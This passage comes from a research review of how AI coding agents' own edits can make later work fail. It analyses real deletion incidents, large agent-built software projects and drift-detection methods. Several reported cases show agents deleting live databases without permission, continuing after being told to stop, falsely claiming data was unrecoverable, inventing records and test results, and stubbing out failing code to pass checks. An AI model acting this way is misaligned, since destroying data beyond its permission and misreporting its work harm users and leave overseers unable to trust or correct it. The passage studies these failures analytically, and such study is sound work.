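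Evidence on wider trends is weaker. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) compares trends in technical debt before and after an intervention date in 1,091 Python projects. Code debt accelerated in small and medium projects but not in large ones, where design debt grew and architectural debt shrank. GitClear and GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes and found that work on restructuring old code fell by 74% after 2023 (LeadDev, 2026). Both companies sell tools to software teams. Comparing years also can't separate the effect of agents from other changes in the industry.

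### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

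That makes the company a closer match to self-induced shift than the open-source projects, because its agents must often have worked on agent-written code. The productivity gain grew over time, whereas it should have shrunk if the agents' edits had quickly made later work harder. Compared with before they adopted AI, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months and twice as many after nine. However, the models improved and developers gained practice over the same period. He and colleagues could not separate these influences, and either could have outweighed the effect of a real decline in the code.

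Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. Inherited code may have held the agents back in the older repositories, although people wrote most of that code. These repositories also use older technology, which may explain the smaller gain instead.

Quality did not decline on the available measures. The share of pull requests that revert earlier ones fell slightly. After merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. The number of reverts still rose because output grew. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it had been, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

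Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert rate could therefore have stayed flat because the code was as good as before, or because the company was catching fewer of its faults.

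Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features, which grew 2.1-fold. He and colleagues had no records of what each fix repaired, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They regard the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality at a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. They did not measure code complexity and had no data on outages or other incidents.

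## Incidents in databases, file systems and infrastructure

Field studies count commits and reverts, so they rarely show how a particular edit led to a particular failure. Accounts of individual accidents give the order of events, sometimes to the minute. In most of the accidents that became news, an agent deleted something valuable. These accidents differ in what the agent had done beforehand, and only some are examples of self-induced shift, though journalists tend to treat them as a single type of event.

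### Telling chains from single actions

An incident is a chain if an earlier change by the agent made the final step harmful, or much more harmful than it would otherwise have been. It is a single action if the agent had not altered the environment in any relevant way before taking the destructive step.

An agent's earlier changes to its environment are sometimes irrelevant to a later failure. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working copy of a project. Thirty seconds later, all 29 of his active worktrees and all his uncommitted changes were gone. Claude Code can create worktrees itself, one for each task. But even if it had created all 29, the failure would still be a single action, because the earlier work would only have supplied what the agent later deleted, without making the deletion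 command any more dangerous.

The agent must also have made the relevant change itself. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*, a Ukrainian news article mainly about another case, describes an incident involving Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. She tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. On her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. Yue caused the shift by moving the assistant to a different mailbox, so it was external.

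### A course platform deleted with Terraform

The best-documented chain of events happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. On 26 February 2026 he lost his course platform's live database, which held two and a half years of students' work. He described the loss, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly.

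The accident involved Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure, such as networks and databases, from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a list called the state file. The command "apply" builds whatever is in the description but not on the list, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list.

Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the infrastructure that already ran the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. The evening then went as follows:

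1. At about 10 pm, Claude Code ran Terraform on Grigorev's new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform started to build the whole infrastructure again. Grigorev had expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He had set the agent to act without asking permission, and by the time he stopped it, some duplicates already existed.
2. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. It began to remove them individually with Amazon's command-line tool.
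3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive, so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the current state file with the one for the live course platform, and Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent then proposed to use "destroy", on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev let it go ahead. At about 11 pm, the command deleted the live database, its automatic backups and the rest of the platform's infrastructure.

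The effect of "destroy" depended entirely on the state file at the time:

| Point in the evening | Resources in the state file | What "destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | None | Nothing |
| After the interrupted run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The agent's argument for the command was sound until the agent unpacked the archive. This is a small case of concept shift, because the task and the command stayed the same but the agent's own edit changed which decision was right.

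Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. While the old state file was missing, the live platform was not on the list of resources that "destroy" would delete. The command could reach the platform only after the agent replaced that list with the old state file.

The accident required both the agent's earlier changes and several decisions by Grigorev. He combined the two projects, switched off the permission checks, supplied the archive before the clean-up had finished and let the last command run. He blames himself rather than the agent.

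Grigorev got the data back only because Amazon had kept a copy that he could not see. Restoring it, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, took 24 hours. He has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so a new laptop can no longer cause duplicates. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project, so deleting one project no longer deletes the other. He now makes backups that Terraform does not manage, and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

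### A backup in the wrong place

A shorter chain occurred in August 2026, when someone asked Claude Opus 5 to back up files on a Windows computer. Ygor (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 применила патч Бармина*, summarises it on a Russian Linux forum:

1. The agent wrote the user's folder as "/c/Users/harih" instead of "C:\Users\harih", and the backup ended up in the wrong place.
2. The agent decided to delete the misplaced copy.
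3. The deletion command covered far more than the copy. Ygor writes that it covered the whole disk, while Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* puts the loss at the user's profile directory.

The incident passes the test because the agent was undoing its own error, and without the misplaced copy it would have had nothing to delete. The unusual path may explain how it confused the copy with the original. Some Windows programs would take "/c/Users/harih" to mean a new folder named "c" on the current drive, while Unix-style command lines for Windows treat it as another name for the user's real home folder. If the agent created the copy with one type of program and deleted it with the other, the same path would have referred to two different folders. This explanation is a guess. The evidence for the whole case is also weaker than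 for Grigorev's, because it comes from a forum summary and a news headline rather than from the affected person.

Another accident may also have been a chain. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes finding that git, the version-control program, no longer tracked 876 files containing 181,122 lines, which left only seven files in the repository. The author blamed one commit and thought Claude was probably involved. That is not enough to tell whether an earlier change by the agent had made the commit harmful.

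The damage here was easy to reverse because the files were still on the disk and the earlier commits were intact. In imitation-learning theory, this means that u, the difficulty of recovery, was small. In Grigorev's case, u depended on whether Amazon had kept a copy.

### The junctions and the 48,000 files

The accident with the most press coverage in September 2026 is hard to classify. A developer asked Claude Code to repair programs for analysing historical stock-options data. He told it to copy the files, test its changes on the copies and leave the originals alone. According to 24 Канал, ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the mirror.

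Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most complete sequence of events. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror copy in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to other locations on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there.

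The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 (87%) belonged to the live project. The script also damaged the project's git data. A list of file names survived, but the stored contents and history did not, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

How to classify this incident depends on who created the junctions, and the news reports don't identify who did or when. Antipov refers to an existing script and an old mirror, which suggests that the mirror predated the last task, but not by how long. If the agent built it, in one of the ten earlier tasks or in a previous session, this would be a clear chain, because the agent's own shortcut would have made a routine clean-up disastrous. If the developer built it, the agent took a single destructive action in an environment someone else had prepared. The incident would then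 illustrate the second of the three claims, that inherited conditions make later work worse, but would not support the third.

The agent wrote the deletion script, but that alone does not make the incident a case of self-induced distribution shift, because writing a faulty script and running it immediately are parts of one action. The script would count as an earlier change if the agent had left it in the project and a later session had run it without knowing it was faulty.

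The four articles on this incident all depend on one person's account, so their number adds little to the evidence. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and Antipov cites the same post. 24 Канал and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both draw on TechRadar. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

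### Live databases

In July 2026, another developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and fix problems. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent erased the database. The project used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files that each record one change. To compare structures, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and then rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

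Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could restore much of this from backups and other sources. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the outdated migrations folder did not include them.

The two losses should be judged separately. Emptying the live database was a single action that an up-to-date migrations folder would not have prevented. The loss of the two tables also depended on the folder being outdated. If the agent had earlier changed the database without recording a migration, its own omission made the later accident worse, but Antipov does not report whether the agent or the developer left the folder out of date.

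In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database and all the backups stored with it. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally deleted them in nine seconds with one request to the company's hosting provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted about the loss as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

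*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and says that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had deleted the storage volume, without permission, to fix a login credential mismatch. Mallett reports no earlier change by the agent that caused the mismatch or made the deletion more dangerous, so the case counts as a single action.

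The agent's confession is weak evidence about what caused the accident. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record of the conversation and the question it was just asked, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong. The record of the request to Railway is better evidence of what the agent did, though it can't show why.

A similar explanation makes a well-known case from July 2025 hard to judge. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false. According to Lemkin, the agent had also filled a database with thousands of invented people and reported false test results.

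Invented records change the working state in a way that could mislead the agent in a later task, but Lemkin did not trace the deletion to them. The agent said it had panicked on seeing empty query results. If its own earlier edits had made those results empty, they would have led to the deletion, but this explanation is no more reliable than the one from PocketOS. It is therefore unclear whether the incident was a case of self-induced distribution shift.

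### A folder that did not exist

In another case from July 2025, a failed change may have started a chain. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder on a Windows computer. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. When a destination folder does not exist, Windows can rename the file to the folder's name instead. Each file then replaced the one before it.

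The failed command did not change the computer. It changed only the agent's record of its own work, which now included a folder that did not exist. A fresh session that listed the files would not have had this false record. The first move did change the computer, by leaving a file under the name intended for the folder. That move lost no data, and the second move destroyed the file only because the agent had just put it there.

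If Gupta's reconstruction is right, this incident is a chain, although it probably lasted only seconds. Gupta's files would have survived if the agent had checked the result of its first command. In the Terraform case, Grigorev's agent needed instead to check a file that it had replaced after forming a correct view of the duplicates.

### Faulty clean-up commands

Two other deletions look like chains at first. *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes one of them. In August 2026, a developer called Guillemot, tired of agents leaving files in a temporary directory, asked Claude Fable 5 for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete it afterwards. Because the script would delete files permanently, Fable 5 started a separate review of the code it had written. Anthropic's safety system then switched the task,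 first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, an older model.

Opus 4.8 tested whether a script would refuse to delete the user's home directory, and it did. For the test, Opus 4.8 had stored the home directory's path in a variable, and it then used the same variable in the command meant to clean up afterward. That command deleted 700 GB from the home directory, including a week of work, and left the test's temporary directory untouched.

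This case is borderline, but it fits better as a single action. The agent's earlier step determined what the later one deleted, but it did so through a variable that disappears when the program ends and is not part of the working state. Setting that variable to a path and then deleting the path is a mistake within a single procedure, like a faulty line in a script.

The second case is a user's report on Cursor's forum, *[Windows] Agent Shell*. An agent had converted a spreadsheet and tried to delete one temporary folder. A backslash before a closing quotation mark changed how Windows read the command, so it ran through the entire drive. Windows logged about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent concluded that the clean-up had failed, although the error messages already named folders at the top of the drive. This was also a single action, since the command would have done the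 same damage if someone else had created the folder.

### A television edit with a disputed cause

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost months of editing a few weeks before its release. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The backup system had also failed, so the editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage.

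The two explanations could both be true, because giving an agent permission to delete a finished season would also be a human error. But without an account of the commands that led to the loss, it is impossible to say whether an agent deleted the edit, let alone what it had changed before.

### Verdicts

| Incident | Earlier change by the agent | Later failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course platform, February 2026 | Created duplicates and replaced the state file | "Destroy" deleted the live platform | Chain |
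| Windows backup, August 2026 | Put a backup in the wrong place | Removing it deleted the user's own files | Chain |
| Git repository | Unknown | Git stopped tracking 876 files | Unclear |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Left a file under the missing folder's name | Later moves overwrote earlier files | Chain, if the reconstruction is right |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Unknown, as it may have created the junctions | Clean-up deleted 48,218 live files | Unclear |
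| Website database, July 2026 | None known, but the migrations were out of date | Prisma reset 22 tables | Single action; unclear for two tables |
| Replit, July 2025 | Invented data, with no known link to the deletion | Deleted a live database | Unclear |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Unknown | Loss of a finished season | Unclear |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None reported | Deleted a database and its backups | Single action |
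| Home directory, August 2026 | Set a variable in the same test | Deleted 700 GB | Single action, borderline |

At least six of the accidents, including the loss of Gaubert's worktrees and the wiped drive, happened while an agent was cleaning up. An earlier change can easily cause trouble during clean-up, because the agent has to distinguish what it created from what was there before. Grigorev's agent relied on the state file to make that distinction, but it had already replaced the file. Clean-up always involves deletion, though, so it would appear often in a collection of deletions even if earlier changes had not contributed.

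### How often chains happen

Grigorev's well-documented account shows that an agent's own changes can turn a reasonable command into a destructive one, even with a person watching. One case can't show how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many times agents ran similar commands without an accident.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is a larger collection, with 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits from a high count. Even if every case is genuine, this collection also doesn't give a rate. The 188 accidents would be one per 53,000 sessions if agents had run ten million sessions over the same period, or one per 5.3 million if they had run a billion. Many accidents also go unreported, so the true rate would be higher in either case, by an unknown amount.

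The count does not separate chains from single actions, and even the share of chains among published accidents would be a poor guide to how common chains are. People usually begin their accounts shortly before the deletion, so they can easily leave out an edit from the previous week. Some accidents that look like single actions may therefore have had an earlier cause that nobody recorded. Someone looking back for a cause can also give an unrelated edit too much importance.

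Sudden losses are also more likely to become news. A missing database is obvious within minutes, while the swallowed error in the Lyon example would lower a sales figure for months without anyone calling it an incident. The chain on Grigorev's laptop took about an hour, and the one in Gupta's folder probably took seconds. Neither case shows faults building up over dozens of tasks or provides a value for feedback strength. To estimate how often chains occur, researchers would need complete logs from a large sample of agent sessions, including those where nothing went wrong.

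## Large software projects built mainly by agents

In 2026, agents completed several projects that took thousands of steps, which disproves the claim that an agent's mistakes must eventually stall a long project by making later work harder. At the 4% failure rate used earlier, the chance of completing a thousand tasks without a failure is about two in a billion billion, but this calculation doesn't include repair. In the illustrative model, faults level off if the repair rate exceeds the strength of the feedback from earlier mistakes. The completed projects don't measure how strong that feedback was.

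### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and its developers kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the project cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

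Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for bugs without seeing the first agent's reasoning. At that point none of the new code worked. Agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and started on the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

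The agents caused some of the obstacles. Two minutes into the full translation, they began running git commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

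Sumner's general rule was to fix the process that produced bad code instead of fixing the code by hand. In the illustrative model, repairing one function lowers the number of existing faults once, while a better instruction lowers a, the number of new faults each later task adds.

### Why a port is a favourable case

When agents port a program, their edits do not change the original code they work from. In Bun's port, each Rust file came from an unchanged Zig file, so a mistake in one translation did not alter the original for the next. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so the same tests worked before and after the port. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that agents skipped or deleted none of them. In the Lyon example, by contrast, the agent took the expected result from its own faulty import.

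The agents had to work on one another's Rust code while fixing compiler errors and failing tests, so self-induced shift still occurred. The old tests exposed much of the resulting damage, which kept the repair rate high.

A smaller port had an even stricter test for correctness. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to translate parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. He directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The work took two weeks and caused no regressions.

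A reference can catch errors only in the behaviour it covers. Engineer's Codex (2026) warns in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that agents miss the hidden behaviour of an old system. By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in Bun, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the file was never added and live reloading of web pages sometimes broke.

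Another regression began as a shortcut in the agents' own early work. The Zig program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048 or more. During translation, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, but no later phase did. The limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. The smaller blocks also made Bun crash by exposing an old off-by-one error, a human mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

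The port also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, adopted the Rust version before its official release because it passed tests that the Zig version had failed. The official release, described in *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 August. Fifteen days later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) announced fixes for 202 issues. It is unclear how many of these the port had caused, so 19 is best read as a minimum.

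### GitHub's port in stages

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime, which manages the sessions, tools and model calls of its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece while people were using it. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the work and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. According to Engineer's Codex, Toub estimated that the project took about $120,000 in model use and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

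*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the code, while Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. It also reports that no human read all 800,000 lines. The code arrived in 128 pull requests, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). They averaged over 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can check closely, so the team also relied heavily on automated tests.

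Each pull request replaced one component, and the team published 135 releases along the way. Users were therefore running the new components while agents were still translating others, and could report a fault before much later work depended on it. In Bun's case, all the new code arrived in one merge. The disadvantage of GitHub's approach was that the reference changed more during the port. Downie (2026) quotes Toub in *Making the migration affordable* as saying that the rest of the team kept greatly expanding the runtime during that time. Those changes came from outside the port, but they still changed what its agents had to reproduce.

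### New software without an old version

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the clearest case of agents approaching a limit in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in about two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Carlini mostly left the agents alone and worked on the tests and tools around them.

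Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter checks to stop new commits from breaking working code. He then tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and fixes still often broke existing features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

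Compounding would produce this pattern, but so would growth alone, because a larger compiler has more features to break and more connections between them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have the same agents add the same features to a human-written compiler of similar size.

Developers of a new compiler can use an existing one as a reference. When Carlini's agents first tried to build the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to build the rest. If the kernel failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had built, so different agents could look for different bugs.

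The million-line internal OpenAI product that Lopopolo describes had no such counterpart for comparison. Three engineers, later seven, began with an empty repository in August 2025 and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Codex tended to copy poor patterns, which is feedback in the sense of the illustrative model. The team spent Fridays, 20% of the working week, on clean-up but could not keep pace with Codex's output.

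Codex does the scheduled clean-up tasks that replaced them as well as the new work, so it raises the rate of both. The engineers also wrote their preferences down as rules and had automatic checks reject code that broke the project's structure, which left Codex fewer bad patterns to copy. Pull requests per engineer rose as the team grew, rather than stalling. However, Lopopolo gives no count of regressions and says the team does not yet know how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

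### EvoX Genesis

A research system called EvoX Genesis makes checking a condition of inheritance. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, describe an agent's starting point as

w = (v, p)

where v is an accepted version of the whole project and p is the folder in which the agent may make changes. The agent works in a separate copy and returns a proposed change. A parent agent then reviews it, using the compiler, regression tests and checks of how the parts fit together. If the parent accepts the change, the project advances to a new version, v′, and later agents start from that. If not, v stays the same. Agents can divide their work among others in subfolders, and each agent's conversation disappears when it finishes.

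Only mistakes that pass review therefore become part of another agent's working state. Agents also write tests and notes that become part of the accepted version, so they can change the standards later agents use to judge their work.

Huang and colleagues report four studies. In the first, agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, wrote a C compiler from nothing. It took 123.4 hours, 1,019 completed agent sessions and $44.38 in model fees, and produced 219,676 lines of Rust. The researchers tested it at three points on the same 100 randomly generated C programs:

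| Result | First test | After repairs | After a later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 93 | 93 |
| Would not compile | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Compiled wrongly | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Timed out, also with the established compiler Clang | 4 | 7 | 7 |

No program failed after it had passed. This is evidence against runaway regressions, though it comes from only 100 programs and one later revision. The final compiler also passed all 220 cases in a standard C test suite and 32 of 36 in another. It handled real programs such as the database SQLite, but Huang and colleagues did not try it on Linux. Its results therefore don't show that Carlini's agents could have gone further with a better process.

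The second study tested whether new agents could continue an existing project. It started with a different compiler, which agents using the model GLM 5.2 had written. One group of new agents used GLM and another used DeepSeek, with no access to the original conversations. Both groups extended the compiler. The GLM group's final version passed 1,445 of 1,448 cases from a collection of LLVM test programs, and the DeepSeek group's passed all 1,820 of its cases.

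Those scores are hard to compare because the set of tests changed. DeepSeek's set began with 1,870 cases, and 50 were removed in documented exclusions. Some changes to the testing were justified, since 190 of 275 early failures occurred because the test program compared outputs incorrectly. But the exclusions also covered features that the compiler did not support. If all 50 excluded cases would have failed, the score on the original set would be 97.3% instead of 100%. The difference is small here, but dropping failing tests can raise a score to 100% without any improvement in the software.

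In the third study, also a port, agents rewrote 13 modules of MESA, a program that simulates the evolution of stars, from 139,414 lines of Fortran to 89,946 lines of Rust. This took 33.2 hours and cost $10.64. On six calculations, the Rust version ran 1.55 to 6.87 times as fast as the Fortran version. Two results matched exactly, and the others differed by at most about three parts in a billion. In a separate check, a difference about ten times as large came from the Fortran code, which rounded some intermediate values more coarsely. The port left out the parts of MESA that use these modules to simulate whole stars, so an error that appears only when everything runs together could have gone undetected.

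In the fourth study, agents wrote a program that draws three-dimensional graphics in the browser, following the WebGL standard. The work took 65.9 hours in August 2026 and cost $36. In three complete runs of the same 2,019 test pages, the program passed 1,954, 1,996 and 2,017. Between the first two runs, agents fixed 39 failing pages for the newer version of the standard and broke five that had worked. Checking each change before accepting it had not prevented these regressions, but by the last run all pages for that version passed.

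The program did much worse on tests of complete scenes than on the standard's tests. Only 16 of 38 selected pages from one graphics library, and 13 of 16 scenes from another, looked close enough to the reference images. Agents had fixed nearly all the faults that the standard's tests could reveal, but other faults remained.

Huang and colleagues ran each study once and did not run a comparison without the acceptance step. The results show that agents can build on accepted work for a thousand sessions, but not how much of the success is due to the checking, the model or the choice of tasks. People also supplied the goals and outside tests, and decided when each major phase began.

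### Selection, interests and short follow-up

The people who ran these projects wrote the accounts of them. Teams whose projects failed have less reason to publish, so the accounts don't show how often such projects succeed. Most of the organisations also benefit from a good result. Anthropic owns Bun and employs both Sumner and Carlini, OpenAI sells Codex, and GitHub used Copilot to rebuild Copilot. Huang and colleagues were testing their own system. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, since Bun's code is public and anyone can run its tests, but OpenAI's product is internal.

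Every project had some outside correction. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and rewrote their instructions. Carlini's agents were more independent, but he kept improving their tests and tools. The projects' success is therefore compatible with the much lower scores in SWE-Milestone, where agents don't see the results of the hidden tests and nobody steps in.

The follow-up is also short. Sumner wrote eight weeks after the merge, and GitHub's account appeared in September 2026. Errors had many chances to compound over the thousands of edits in these projects. But the edits mostly served a goal that was fixed from the start, so the accounts provide little evidence about how much technical debt hinders work when requirements change. Microsoft has followed a coding agent's contributions to the .NET runtime for ten months, but people built most of that codebase.

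Huang and colleagues plan repeated experiments that would give better evidence about causes. One will compare fresh sessions with continuous ones, and agents that delegate with agents that do not. Another will keep the code fixed, vary only the notes and records that agents inherit, and count the regressions that follow.

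## Ways to detect the shift

When an agent starts to fail more often, its team needs to find out whether the project has become harder to work on and, if so, whether the agent's own edits made it harder. A rising failure rate is not enough to establish either, because people may have begun to assign harder tasks, or the model's provider may have changed the model. The available methods address different parts of the problem, and researchers have tested only some of them on agents.

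| Method | What it can show | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift detectors | Some measured quantity has changed | On data streams |
| Deliberate variation of a system's output | The output changes the system's later inputs | On simulated streams; only proposed for coding agents |
| Same tasks on an old snapshot and the current project | The project has become harder | A similar comparison on cloud-repair agents; only proposed for coding projects |
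| Same tasks on an agent's version and a human one | The agent's edits made it harder | On coding agents |
| Authorship records | Who wrote the code involved in a failure | Routine in programming; used in studies of agents' code |
| Regression tracking | Whether old features break faster over time | On coding agents |
| Complexity trends | The structure of the code has changed | On coding agents, with weak results |
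| Tests the agent cannot edit | An edit broke behaviour that the agent can't redefine | On coding agents |
| State comparison and undo | An action made a live system worse | On cloud-repair agents |
| Data invariants | Stored data break a fixed rule | Routine in databases; only proposed for this purpose |

### Ordinary drift detectors

A drift detector monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alarm when recent values differ from older ones by more than chance would explain. For a coding agent, the stream could record whether each task failed or how many tokens it took. One widely used detector, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part after each new result. In the version described in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), it raises an alarm if the two error rates differ by more than

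ε = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m )

Here |W| is the number of results in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is a setting that makes false alarms rarer when lowered. With δ = 0.05 and 50 tasks in each part, ε is 0.30, so a failure rate of 10% would have to rise above 40% to trigger an alarm. With 500 tasks in each part, a rise of 11 percentage points would be enough, but a team would rarely want to wait for 1,000 tasks.

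Among other detectors, DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, and Page–Hinkley adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. In the tests in *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one standard artificial stream. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in that stream, and DDM raised false alarms at every setting. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also describes ADWIN as sensitive but prone to false alarms, but it lists DDM among the detectors that raise few. A detector's results on one set of streams are therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a software project.

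A detector compares two periods, so even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause of a shift. Anything that changed between the periods could be responsible, including the agent's edits, a colleague's edits and a new library version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on detectors covers whether a change occurred but not what to do about it.

Researchers have tried to narrow down the cause of a shift from its pattern. In the simulations in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), for example, a change in the right answers could lower accuracy while the inputs looked the same. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes tracing a shift back through a map of the system to find whether it began in the system's own data processing or outside it. This could lead a team to the Lyon import, but the map would not show whether an agent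 or a person had written the error handler.

A detector's findings also depend on where it divides the record. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give an example in which an average climbs gradually from 0 to 10. If the record is split in the middle, the averages of the two halves are only about 5 apart. They add that users can seldom verify an alarm, because nobody usually knows when real drift occurred. A model can do better with a detector even if the alarms are wrong, because each alarm triggers retraining and frequent retraining often helps anyway.

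### Performative drift detection

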